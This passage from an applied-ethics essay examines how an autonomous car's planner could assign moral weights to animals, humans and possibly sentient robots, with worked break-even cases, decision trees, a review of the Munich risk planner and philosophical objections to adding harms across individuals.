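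The loss from a fatal collision depends on how many years the victim had left. If the dog has a range of 0.5 and eight good years left, it stands to lose 0.5 × 8 = 4 units. A person with a range of 1 and 40 equally good years left stands to lose 40. The dog's death would then weigh a tenth as much as the person's, while its pain would weigh half as much. The software therefore needs separate figures for pain and death. It also has to count pleasure, so the weights no longer depend only on the capacity to suffer.

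McMahan would reduce the dog's loss further. In his view, how much a being has at stake in its future depends partly on how strongly memories, plans and desires connect it to that future. He describes an "unconnected individual", a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories and wants nothing. He thinks nothing would be lost if such a creature died and an exact replica took its place. A dog does have memories and desires, but its connections over time are probably weaker than ours. If they were half as strong, the figure for its death would fall from a tenth to a twentieth.

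Counting lost years has a serious drawback, because it makes an old person's death matter less than a young person's. McMahan gives a sharper case, in which a 20-year-old will die without a transplant. The surgeons could take the organ from a pig with ten good years ahead of it, or secretly kill a patient who has a few days to live and refuses consent. The pig would lose far more good life than the patient, yet almost everyone thinks the surgeons should kill the pig.

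McMahan concludes that killing a person wrongs her in a way that the loss of future life does not explain. One could therefore add a separate constraint against killing that applies in full to a person of any age and less strictly to animals. In the simplest version, a car would give every human death the same fixed weight and use lost years only to compare animal deaths. This fits the Munich planner, which already ignores age, and the car would not need to estimate how long a pedestrian has left to live.

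### A million worms and one human

In *Computational Morality (Part 1)*, Cooper tests his rule on a trolley problem with a million worms on one track and a human on the other, and he would save the human.

Weighing by suffering alone would not easily give him that answer. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* puts the mean probability that earthworms are sentient at 0.083. If they could suffer a thousandth as much as we can, each would have a weight of 0.000083, and a million of them would count for as much as 83 people. For one person to count for more than a million worms, each worm's weight would have to be below one in a million. That may well be true, but no one has a method for showing it. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, a forum post, says that, as its writer understands Fischer's view, the method behind the welfare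 ranges does not apply to silkworms or similarly simple animals.

Cooper gets his answer by imagining that you will live all million and one lives. As a worm, you would gain little by surviving, because you would die a similar death soon afterwards. As the human, you would lose much more by dying, and you would also experience the grief of each person who mourned you. His answer therefore depends on the value of the life lost and on grief, as well as on the pain of dying.

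His other examples confirm this. He thinks it may be better to save one person of 20 than four people of 90, and he would probably save an alien rather than a human if aliens live for 10,000 years. Both judgments follow if what matters is how much life each has to lose. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about the worms should also be ready to accept it when it favors an alien over a human.

Even with lost life included, the result depends on how much a year of a worm's life is worth compared with a year of a human's, and Cooper doesn't give that number. Suppose the human would have lived another 40 years and each worm another year. The worms together lose a million years, so the human loses more only if a year as a worm is worth less than 1/25,000 of a year as a human. With the weight of 0.000083, the worms' loss comes to 83 human years, which again outweighs the human's. Cooper could add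 the family's grief, but then a hermit would count for less than a popular person, and a stray for less than a pet. His verdict on the worms is probably right, but we accept it because we are already convinced that a worm's life contains almost nothing worth having, and his calculation assumes this.

### Whether a higher status makes pain matter more

So far the weights have followed equal consideration. A dog's pain counts for less only when it is less intense or when we doubt that it exists. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it should also count for less because the dog has a lower moral status. As McMahan describes Kagan's view, status works as a multiplier. If an animal has half a person's status, suffering that is equally bad for both adds −10 to the total when the person feels it and −5 when the animal does.

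Kagan's multiplier would be a third factor in the formula. Under equal consideration, it is 1 for everyone. If it were 0.5 for a dog, the dog's weight would fall from 0.52 to 0.26.

Singer replies that "pain is pain", and DeGrazia asks how intelligence could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters. McMahan takes this point seriously. He recalls having kidney stones, when the pain left him unable to think, and supposes that a dog could suffer in almost the same way. If a stranger could relieve only one of them and tossed a coin to decide which, McMahan might complain that a fellow human should have favoured him, or that he was losing more because of the pain. But he doubts that he could honestly complain that his status was higher.

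Still, he leans slightly towards Kagan. He finds it hard to believe that our reason to spare a person pain is no stronger than our reason to spare an unconnected creature the same pain. He also thinks that status makes killing a person worse than killing a pig. He sees no deep difference between reasons against killing and reasons against causing pain, so if status affects one, it should affect the other. He concludes that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering, but probably not much less.

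The argument from killing has a good reply. In the transplant case the dying patient refuses, and the surgeons would be overriding his decision about his own life. A pig has made no such decision. Respect for people's choices could therefore explain why killing the patient is worse, even if the pig's pain matters just as much. The comparison with the unconnected creature may also be less equal than it looks, because it is very hard to imagine a person's pain without also imagining that she dreads it and will remember it.

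Rethink Priorities considers a hierarchy of moral status very hard to defend, but accepts that anyone who believes in one could reasonably discount the organization's estimates. The larger danger for a designer is discounting twice for the same reason. If a dog's simpler mind has already lowered its estimated capacity from 1 to 0.55, lowering its weight again with a status multiplier based on that same simpler mind needs a separate justification.

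McMahan suggests setting the multiplier at 1 for the simplest creatures and raising it for persons, so that no one's pain is given less weight than how bad it is for them. If a dog's multiplier stays at half a person's, this makes no difference when a car compares a dog with a pedestrian. But it doubles the weight of both relative to considerations such as lost time, so the car would drive more carefully around everyone.

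### Adding what a being does for others

In *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, Braus (2025) would keep the capacity to suffer as a test of moral status and add a second test, how reliably a being reduces suffering overall. Honeybees and mosquitoes may be about equally able to suffer, but bees pollinate plants that many animals eat, while mosquitoes spread disease. Braus thinks that if we had to harm one or the other, anyone who judges actions by their consequences must spare the bees. He infers that bees have the higher moral status.

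He applies the test to humans as well. He ranks humanity far above other species because we have an unusual urge to help others, including strangers and other animals. Individuals vary, and someone who reliably causes suffering can have a weight below zero. In an overcrowded lifeboat, he would throw out a violent psychopath before a guide dog.

Braus expects people to find this dangerous, since governments have often declared some group harmful and treated its members accordingly. He replies that his test is based on what an individual does, never on group membership, and that anyone who abused it would lose status for doing so. He answers the complaint that nobody can measure such things by saying that we already judge reliability when we issue driving licences or sentence criminals.

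These answers don't resolve the main problem, which is that he confuses how much a being's own suffering matters with what else will happen if we harm it. Anyone who adds up consequences already counts the animals that would go hungry without bees, so raising the bee's status for the same reason counts them twice. We may need to lock up a psychopath to protect other people, but his toothache hurts him as much as a nurse's hurts the nurse.

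In a car, the proposal would require software that can identify everyone. In one of Cooper's scenarios, a network of devices tracks everybody, and the car receives data indicating that the child in the road is kind and that the children on the pavement are bullies who probably pushed him. Cooper says that, without further information, the car should drive into the bullies. The scenario is a strong argument against giving cars information about people's characters.

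Braus also objects that if a superintelligent machine could suffer far more than we can, equal consideration would let it treat us as we treat cows. But greater intelligence need not bring greater suffering. Even if the machine's pain were a thousand times worse than ours, equal consideration would still count ours in full and would not let the machine disregard us.

### Grading humans

If animals get different weights because their capacities differ, humans might too. McMahan admits that this is a problem for his own position, and he leaves it unsolved. A view that draws fine distinctions of status among animals based on their mental capacities must also draw them among people, which conflicts with the belief that all people are moral equals. A few broad levels, with all humans on the top one, would avoid this conflict in practice, much as the law lets everyone vote at 18. But babies would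 be on the top level only because of their species or their future, which defenders of the test of reason also appeal to.

Proportional weighting is easier to defend than a hierarchy of status because it grades the capacity to suffer, not intelligence. There is no good reason to think that a person with a profound intellectual disability feels a broken leg less than a professor does. But people do differ in how much they can suffer. Jo Cameron, an extreme case that Chalmers cites, feels no physical pain. A doctor with one dose of morphine would be right to give it to another patient before her. This would not demean her, because her life and wishes count as much as anyone's.

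A car's designers should still set the weight at 1 for every human. They can't measure how much a stranger on a crossing can suffer, and people have a poor record of guessing. Fischer and Sebo cite studies in which health workers systematically underestimated patients' pain, and others in which racism and sexism appeared to influence how they interpreted patients' reports. A system that graded pedestrians by their presumed capacity to suffer would probably learn the same prejudices.

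The software would treat dogs much as it treats humans. It would give every dog the same weight, because it can't measure how much an individual dog is able to suffer either. This is a reply to critics who might call the approach covert speciesism because it protects humans from a comparison that dogs have to undergo.

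## Computing a driving decision from the weights

Once every being has a weight, the planner can add up the expected harm on each candidate path and choose the path with the lowest total:

*cost of a path = sum, over all beings affected, of (probability of harm × severity × moral weight)*

This is the Munich planner's risk calculation with a moral weight added, which brings in animals and robots.

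A designer can borrow a published scale of severity for human injuries. The U.S. Department of Transportation rates each level of injury as a fraction of a death, so that officials can judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates lorries and buses, uses the same fractions.

| Injury | Severity | Number that equal one death |
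|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 1.7 |
| Fatal | 1 | 1 |

The fractions reflect lost years of healthy life, so they cover more than pain. For an animal's death, the cases below use a severity of 1 and a weight for lost life, calculated as in the previous section. The result is about 0.1 for a dog, which is close enough to use for a cat as well.

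All the other inputs, including every probability, are illustrative, and a carmaker would have to replace them with measurements. It couldn't get the weights by measuring, though. Lin (2016) writes in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that values are something that "we humans must stipulate and ideally agree upon".

### Case A: braking hard for a cat

A cat runs out in front of the car, and a van is following too closely. Hard braking cuts the chance of killing the cat from 0.9 to 0.2. It also raises the chance of a minor injury to the van's driver by 0.019.

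- Harm added: 0.019 × 0.003 × 1 = 0.000057
- Harm avoided: (0.9 − 0.2) × 1 × the cat's weight = 0.7 × the cat's weight

The two are equal when the cat's weight is 0.000057 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.00008, which is the break-even weight. The car should brake if a cat's life counts for more than about one twelve-thousandth of a person's, so people who disagree widely about how much a cat's life counts can still agree about braking.

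The result depends more on the worst injury than on the most likely one. If braking also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the van's driver, the break-even weight would nearly triple, to 0.00022. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 0.0015. That is still far below 0.1, but engineers who estimated only the bruises would miss most of the expected harm.

The software may also be wrong that the object is a cat. If the object has a 40 per cent chance of being a cat and is otherwise a plastic bag, the break-even weight rises to 0.0002. At a weight of 0.1, the car should brake hard for anything with more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being a cat.

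That result follows from the inputs, because a weight of 0.1 makes one cat's life worth 33 minor injuries. It still sounds absurd, since if the chance were 1 in 1,000, a thousand such stops would slightly injure 19 people and save an average of 0.7 cats. Anyone who finds the value of 33 injuries too high has a reason to lower the weight. The planner's candidates should also include gentler braking, which might save most of the cats and injure hardly anyone.

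### Case B: leaving the road for a dog

This time the car can avoid a dog only by leaving the road. Doing so has a 0.8 chance of saving the dog and adds a 0.01 chance of killing the passenger. The break-even weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0125. With a weight of 0.1, the harm avoided is 0.08, eight times the harm added, so the car should swerve under the rule. Halving the weight, as McMahan's view might require, doesn't change the answer. The next section discusses whether any car should risk its passenger's life like this.

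The 0.01 chance of death is very hard to estimate in the moment. Lin lists some of the factors that affect it, including ditches, trees, oncoming traffic, the tyres and whether people are wearing seat belts. If the true chance is above 0.08, the car should stay on the road even if the dog's weight is 0.1. The break-even weight also rises with the number of passengers, reaching 0.05 with four people on board who each face a 0.01 chance of death.

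A deer would change the human side of the calculation because, as Lin points out, hitting a large animal can injure the occupants more than spinning off the road. If hitting the deer carried a 0.004 chance of killing the passenger, leaving the road would add only 0.006 to that risk, and the break-even weight would fall to 0.0075. If hitting it were more dangerous to the passenger than leaving the road, the car should swerve even if deer had no moral standing.

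Misclassification can change the decision in either direction. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the object is a dog, and otherwise it is a bag, the expected benefit falls to 0.008 and the car should stay on the road. But the object might instead be a crawling child. Because a child's weight is 1, the break-even weight of 0.0125 is also the break-even probability, so a chance of more than 1.25 per cent that the object is a child would by itself justify leaving the road.

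**Counting pain but not death.** If a rule counts only pain, the passenger's death also counts only for the pain it involves. The answer then depends on how each of them would die:

- If both would die instantly, neither death adds anything to the score, and the planner would choose on comfort or lost time.
- If the dog would die slowly and the passenger instantly, the car should leave the road even if this were certain to kill the passenger.
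- If both would suffer equally badly before dying, the break-even weight is still 0.0125. But the dog's weight is now its 0.52 for pain, so the case for leaving the road is about five times stronger than before.

A designer might try to repair this by counting death for humans only. The car would then never leave the road to avoid killing a dog instantly, but it would leave the road to spare a dog pain that was at least 2.4 per cent as bad as a human death, or about half as bad as a moderate injury. A car going fast enough to kill the dog instantly would therefore have less reason to avoid the dog than a slower car that would injure it, so the rule has to count death for both humans and dogs.

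### Case C: a road covered with crabs

Suppose 300 migrating crabs are spread across the last kilometre of road to a hotel. The car can crush them all, or the passenger can wait an hour until they have crossed.

To compare these, the designer has to put a price on time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, values a life at $13.2 million. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, an hour's wait is equivalent to 0.0000015 of a human death. Dividing that by 300 crabs gives a break-even weight of 0.000000005 per crab.

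The earlier figure for a crab was 0.024. If the crab has five years left to live and a person has 40, the crab's death has a weight of 0.024 × 5 ÷ 40 = 0.003. The car should wait, and the margin in favor of waiting is enormous.

But the same weight makes 300 crabs count for 0.9 of a person. If the passenger has chest pains and waiting adds a 10 per cent chance of death, the break-even weight is 0.1 ÷ 300 = 0.00033, a ninth of the crab's weight, so the car should still wait. It should drive on only if waiting adds more than a 90 per cent chance of death.

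Few people would accept this, and the estimate is far too weak to support it. Rethink Priorities' range for crabs starts at zero, and with a weight of zero the car should drive on even if that saves the passenger only a minute.

Small recognition errors also add up. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of fallen leaves for crabs, it will count 300 crabs on a road with 30,000 leaves, and the car won't move. If it labels crabs as a rough road surface, the car will drive over all of them. A map with the dates of the migration would be more reliable than counting crabs from the car.

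### Case D: a delivery robot that might be sentient

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it is, has as much to lose as a person. Its weight is then 0.01. If hard braking would have the same effects as in Case A, braking is the better choice by a wide margin.

If the car could save the robot only by leaving the road, as in Case B, the harm avoided would be 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 added, so the car should stay on the road. But if the chance of sentience were 2 per cent, the harm avoided would be 0.016, and the car should risk its passenger's life for a machine that almost certainly feels nothing. No existing test can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent one, and the robot's maker would have an incentive to argue for the higher figure.

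The problem is worse with a convoy of ten such robots, because their combined weight of 0.1 is enough to make the car leave the road. If they are all the same model, though, probably either all of them can suffer or none can. There would then be a 99% chance that the car had endangered its passenger to protect robots that cannot suffer.

The "robot" might also be a person in a costume. A 1 per cent chance of that adds as much to the score as a 1 per cent chance that a robot is sentient. Better cameras and training data can reduce the uncertainty about whether it is a person.

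### Case E: driving more slowly at night

A car has to drive 20 km at night through woodland with a lot of wildlife. The trip takes 15 minutes at 80 km/h and 20 minutes at 60 km/h. Suppose the lower speed cuts the chance of killing a small mammal on the way by 0.001.

At $20 an hour, five minutes cost about $1.67, which is equivalent to 0.00000013 of a death. The break-even weight is about 0.00013. A mammal with half our welfare range and three good years left has a weight of about 0.04, so the benefit is roughly 300 times the cost.

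Slowing down probably protects the passenger too. If it reduces her chance of dying on the trip by 1 in 8 million, this makes up for the lost time, and the car should slow down even if animals have no moral weight. But a slow car may tempt the driver behind to overtake. If that added a 1 in a million chance of a death, the break-even weight would rise to 0.0011, still well below 0.04.

Unlike the other cases, this one hardly depends on what the car recognises, because a lower speed protects even a hedgehog that the sensors miss. But the designer needs to know which roads have wildlife. On a road with a thousandth as many animals, the break-even weight would be 0.13, and the car should drive at its normal speed.

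### How wrong the weights can be

The margin in this table is the illustrative weight divided by the break-even weight. The answer would change only if the illustrative weight were too high by more than this factor.

| Case | Break-even weight | Illustrative weight | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake hard for a cat | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 1,200 |
| B: leave the road for a dog | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 8 |
| C: wait an hour for crabs | 0.000000005 | 0.003 | 600,000 |
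| C: wait despite chest pains | 0.00033 | 0.003 | 9 |
| D: leave the road for a robot | 0.0125 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| E: slow down at night | 0.00013 | 0.04 | 300 |

Rethink Priorities' lowest estimate for a pig is about a hundredth of its median. If the weights for cats and wild mammals are too high by the same factor, the car should still brake for the cat and slow down at night, but it should no longer leave the road for the dog. A cautious designer could therefore let the car put a person at risk for an animal only when the margin is at least 100. Under that rule, the car would not leave the road for the dog or the robot, and it would get the passenger with chest pains to a doctor.

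The cases also leave out the sequence of decisions that Roff describes. The car can ease off the brake if the dog turns back, but it can't undo leaving the road. The scoring rule doesn't account for this difference unless the designer assigns a value to keeping options open.

### Bendel's decision trees

A designer could avoid most of this arithmetic with a list of yes-or-no questions. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Oliver Bendel explains how to build one. The designer defines the machine's task and goals, lists the available actions, and writes questions whose answers lead to one of them. Each question has a note stating the moral assumption behind it, and may have others about cost or operational safety. Bendel recommends a limit of about 10 to 20 questions.

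In his tree for a self-driving car, the software first checks for an object less than 40 metres ahead, though he admits that a formula based on speed would be better. If the object is a person, the car makes an emergency stop. If it is an animal, the response depends on the species. The car should avoid hitting larger animals and take special care with rare ones. Insects and molluscs are exempt, because braking for them would be uneconomical and could bring cars to a standstill in summer. The car brakes for lifeless objects that are big enough to endanger it or its passengers.

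The tree gives different results in the five cases. It covers only braking, so it could never make the car leave the road for a dog or a robot. Whether the car brakes for the cat depends on the size limit the designer sets. The exemption for insects and molluscs doesn't include crabs, although Bendel's reason for it might. The robot counts as an object. The tree applies only once something is on the road, so it doesn't address slowing down at night.

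The tree's main advantage is that anyone can read it. A critic can find the note about insects and dispute it, which is much harder with a weight inside a planner. Bendel built a similar tree for LADYBIRD, a design for a vacuum cleaner that spares beneficial insects. Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* counts 13 animal-related concepts and artifacts that he and his students have developed since 2012.

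The main weakness is uncertainty, which Bendel acknowledges. The question "Is it an animal?" requires a yes-or-no answer, but the classifier may put the chance at 55 per cent. Some of his questions also don't fit the suffering test. An animal doesn't suffer more because its species is rare, so the question about rarity needs some other justification, such as conservation.

### Adding animals to the Munich planner

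The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues is closer to the scoring rule. To estimate the harm to road user A in a collision with B, the software first calculates the sudden change in A's speed:

*Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)*

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle of the collision. The planner's injury curve takes Δv as its input. The formula for Δv works just as well for a dog. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 20 kg dog that is standing still, the dog's speed changes by about 49 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. But the planner has no injury data for dogs and no weight to assign to their injuries.

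A designer has to do more than add these, because the planner's risk score combines four principles, and animals would cause a different problem in each.

- **Lowest total risk.** This term is the average risk over all road users. Suppose two people face a combined risk of 0.01, an average of 0.005. If the software adds 98 crabs that are in almost no danger, the average falls to 0.0001. Risk now counts for a fiftieth as much against comfort and lost time, so the people are less safe because there are crabs nearby. Dividing by a fixed number would prevent this.
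- **Equality.** This term grows with the differences in risk between road users. If a dog is in great danger and the passenger in none, the planner can improve the score by endangering the passenger. Animals should be left out of this term.
- **Protecting the worst-off.** This term depends on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely it is. In Case B, that is 1 if the car leaves the road and 0.1 if it stays, assuming that hitting the dog can't hurt the passenger. With all the principles weighted equally, the car would stay on the road, the opposite of what the simple sum recommends.
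- **Responsibility.** The planner gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. A dog that runs into the road would lose protection as if it were to blame. The discount should be zero for animals, and arguably for small children too.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which protects only its own car, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their planner put other road users at lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own car was similar. They weighted the principles equally for the test and left society to decide the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Their university announced that it would test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

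The planner's critics include Kirchmair and Paulo, who published a response, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports the criticism that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another, as two of them do in Case B.

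Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in her blind spot can't predict what it will do, which puts her in more danger than the car estimates. They built a planner that also estimates the risk from each road user's point of view, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios. It reduced the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent while increasing the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. A version that considered only the other road users put the car in significant danger without consistently making anyone else much safer.

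This approach could suit animals well. A deer doesn't know what an indicator means, so the software could assume that the deer finds the car very hard to predict. In the simulations, the car drove more cautiously around road users who found it hard to predict.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving system by reinforcement learning while keeping the expected risk to road users below a set limit. Dangerous events are rare in ordinary traffic data, so the training replays them more often than they occur. The same technique might help with animals, which are also rare in the data, but Li and Okhrin include only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as road users. If animals were added, they should have a separate limit, because under a shared one the system could offset a lower risk to hedgehogs with a higher risk to cyclists.

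### A checklist for spotting a bad rule

Someone who has to approve a rule like this can run these tests without knowing the correct weights.

1. Set every animal's weight to zero. If none of the car's decisions change, the rule wasn't protecting animals for their own sake.
2. Make a collision faster and more lethal while keeping everything else the same. If the score improves, the rule isn't counting death properly.
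3. Convert each weight into a plain exchange, such as one cat for 33 minor injuries, and ask whether the designers would defend it in public.
4. Add a hundred crabs that are in no danger. If the car takes less care around people, the rule is averaging where it should be adding.
5. Multiply the number of small animals by ten, then by a hundred, with a passenger who urgently needs a hospital. Find the point at which the car refuses to go.
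6. Change the classifier's confidence from 49 to 51 per cent. A sudden jump from ignoring an animal to making an emergency stop means that the rule is throwing away information about uncertainty.
7. Double the probability that a robot is sentient. If this is enough to make the car risk a person's life, the rule relies on a precision that nobody has.
8. Look at the list of candidate paths. If driving more slowly a minute earlier was never on it, better weights won't help much.

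## The objection that weighing suffering leads to utilitarian trade-offs

In Case C, the scoring rule made a passenger with chest pains wait an hour for 300 crabs to cross the road. A critic could say that better figures would not cure this, because the fault is in the method. On this objection, a rule that gives every being's suffering a weight ends in utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, no matter whose welfare it is. The steps are these:

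1. Every being that can suffer has a moral weight.
2. The weights are all on one scale, so it seems natural to add up harms to different beings. Philosophers call this aggregation.
3. The car takes the path with the smallest total.
4. However small a being's weight is, enough such beings outweigh a person. At 0.003 each, it takes 334 crabs.
5. So the car will sacrifice any individual, human or animal, if this spares the others a larger total of harm.

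The American philosopher Tom Regan raised this objection on behalf of animals as well as people. Warren (1987) explains in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory* that Regan's "Respect Principle" forbids us to treat beings that have value in themselves as "mere receptacles". If only the total of pleasure and pain matters, each individual is just a container for some of it, and harming one is acceptable if others gain enough to make up for it.

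### Cooper's car

David Cooper's post *Computational Morality (Part 1)* shows how far adding up suffering can go in the full version of its case of the kind child and the bullies. If the car knew nothing about the children, Cooper would have it hit the one in the road. It should drive into the bullies instead only because it has data on the children's characters. If it then learns that the people in the car are a terminally ill child and a group planning a terrorist attack, it should perhaps crash into an oncoming lorry. But if the lorry is carrying explosives that would probably kill everyone nearby, the car should hit the bullies after all.

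Cooper describes morality as "harm management by brute data crunching".

Presumably everyone in this scene can suffer to about the same degree, so the capacity to suffer explains none of these changes. The answer changes because Cooper also counts the harm people may do later and the years they have left. Even on his own terms, the decision about the bullies looks wrong, because several children would die instead of one, and their bullying would have to cause enormous misery to outweigh the extra deaths.

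John Rawls complained that utilitarianism treats different people as if they were one person, which is what Cooper does when he imagines living everyone's life in turn. Someone who has a tooth pulled accepts pain now to spare herself worse pain later, but a child whom the car hits gets nothing in return. Cooper partly recognizes this problem in the comments under his post, where he says that it is unfair if the same individual always suffers while others always gain. He also says that suffering should be shared as equally as possible, but a self-driving car can't divide a death among several people.

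He also considers a crowd that would enjoy abusing one person so much that its pleasure outweighed the victim's pain. He replies that decent people would not enjoy this, and that a machine should "humanely destroy" anyone whose happiness depends on abusing others, which is hardly better than allowing the abuse.

### Ten million ants and a neighbour

Small animals raise the same problem because there are so many of them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of three books on moral standing, combines two claims that many people would accept separately. The first is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of a person's capacity. There are about ten million trillion insects, so together they would count as much as about ten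 trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive today.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for a millionth of a person, the colony counts for ten people. If there is a 10 per cent chance that ants can feel anything, it counts for one. If each ant instead counts for 0.012 of a person, the illustrative weight given earlier for a fly, the colony counts for 120,000 people without that discount.

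The argument applies to ordinary driving too. Suppose a summer drive kills 1,000 insects that each had a month left to live. With a weight of 0.012 for pain, each death would have a weight of about 0.000025, calculated in the same way as for the crabs. The drive would be as bad as 0.025 human deaths, and at $13.2 million per life, the trip would have to be worth $330,000 to be justified. If the weight for pain is one millionth instead, the figure falls to about $27, and nobody knows which weight is closer to the truth.

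The list of beings that might count is likely to grow. Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including insects and some AI systems. He thinks there is a low but nonzero chance that nematode worms or plants are sentient, and he does not want to ignore it. In a 2023 article that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss, he accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion": all else being equal, we should choose ants over humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

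Sebo gives practical reasons for not acting on this. Most insects die very young, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and humans may be needed to look after other species. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that such reasons conveniently protect the priorities we already have. An ordinary panel of citizens would not demolish London to save the insects that die there. But if each species had seats on the panel in proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience, and insects had a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of our sentience, they would have about a hundred representatives for every human one.

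Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no side on whether to accept such conclusions or to treat them as proof that a premise is false. Someone who rejects the conclusions can deny that insects suffer, or say that their capacity to suffer is far below a millionth of ours, but nobody can currently show either. The remaining option is to deny that the claims of different beings add up in this way.

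### Why counting does not require adding

That option is open because a test for moral standing does not settle how to combine the claims of those who have it. Bentham's question gives a designer a reason to consider the dog, but it doesn't follow that she should add the dog's suffering to anyone else's. Sebo cites both Singer and Regan as modern defenders of sentientism, broadly understood, although Singer is a utilitarian and Regan was one of utilitarianism's best-known critics.

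People disagree about how to combine claims even when only humans are involved. Akova (2023), in *Artificially sentient beings*, sets out several answers to a case in which we can save either five people or one. A utilitarian saves the five. John Taurek would toss a coin, to give each person an equal chance. Others would hold a lottery in which the five have a 5/6 chance of being saved, and still others would weigh the number of lives saved against the unfairness of giving someone no chance. All of them agree that all six people count. Akova adds that there is almost no work on how to combine claims across species.

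The reply is a better defence of the test of moral standing than of the scoring rule. Proportional weighting sets the strength of each being's claim, but the planner also adds the claims together, and that step needs its own justification. Designers who don't want to defend it can choose among several alternatives.

### Rights for animals

Regan's alternative was to give animals rights. Regan (2025) argues in *The Philosophy of Animal Rights* that nobody has a right to benefit from violating the rights of others, human or animal. On this view, a laboratory may not hurt a few animals to help many patients, however large the benefit.

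An emergency on the road is different, because an innocent party may be harmed whatever the car does. Regan discussed a similar case, in which four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. He would put the dog overboard, because death would be a smaller loss to the dog. *Jamieson on Regan's Rights Theory*, a set of course notes, attributes this to his view that the harm of death depends on the number and variety of opportunities for satisfaction it takes away. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Regan explained that we must compare the harm to one individual with the harm to another, never with the harm to a group, so it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four people. When the harms are roughly equal, however, he would save the larger number.

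On this view, the car should take the passenger with chest pains to the hospital however many crabs it kills, because her death would be a greater loss to her than death would be to any one crab. Regan's theory applies most clearly to animals with memories, desires and some sense of the future, so crabs may not have rights at all. If they do, and the passenger is only going to her hotel, the car should wait, because an hour's delay is a much smaller harm than death, and it should wait just as long for one crab as for 300.

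Case B differs because it involves only one dog and one passenger, so there are no harms to add together. A designer who rejects aggregation still has to choose how to compare the two harms. If Regan's comparison multiplies each harm by its probability, as the scoring rule does, the car still leaves the road. If it compares the deaths themselves, the passenger's death is the greater harm and the car stays on the road.

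The utilitarian reply *Regan Answered* argues that the lifeboat result is horrifying, because Regan would have to sacrifice a million cats, pigs and horses as well, since no number of animals would be large enough to change the result. The course notes record a different criticism, that Regan seems to give up the equal worth of humans and animals once he says that the dog has less to lose. This criticism is weaker, because a doctor who treats the more badly injured of two patients first doesn't think that the other is worth less. The first criticism does raise a real difficulty, because many people who would put one dog overboard would hesitate long before they reached a million.

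Kant thought that only rational beings were ends in themselves, meaning that we may not treat them merely as tools. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard extends this status to animals. She argues that when we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as worth pursuing in its own right. We do this simply as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and animals are such creatures too.

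Korsgaard also holds that whatever is good must be good for someone, so she rejects any attempt to add up what is good for different individuals. Sparing the dog is good for the dog and sparing the passenger is good for the passenger, but there is nobody for whom the sum of the two is good.

In the hotel case, her view clearly implies that the car should wait or take another road, because crushing the crabs to save an hour treats their lives as if they didn't matter. When the passenger has chest pains, this view gives no total of 0.9 to set against the passenger's life. But it also makes it hard to explain why the passenger should come first, since a crab's life is all the crab has. In Case B, a Kantian would ask whether the passenger had agreed to the risk. She might accept a 1 in 100 chance of death for her own dog but refuse it for a stray, and the carmaker should not decide this for her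 without asking.

### Painism and the worst-off victim

Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, bases his theory, painism, on a very pure form of the suffering test. In Ryder (2023), *Speciesism and Painism*, he argues that the same amount of pain matters equally in a dog, a robot or a human, but that we can't add up pains across individuals, because nobody experiences the total.

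He would judge how wrong an event is by the pain of the individual who suffers most, whom he calls the Maximum Sufferer. One individual in agony matters more than a million who suffer slightly. At the scene of a large accident, a painist doctor would first help those in agony and anyone whose life was in immediate danger, then whoever was suffering most among the rest.

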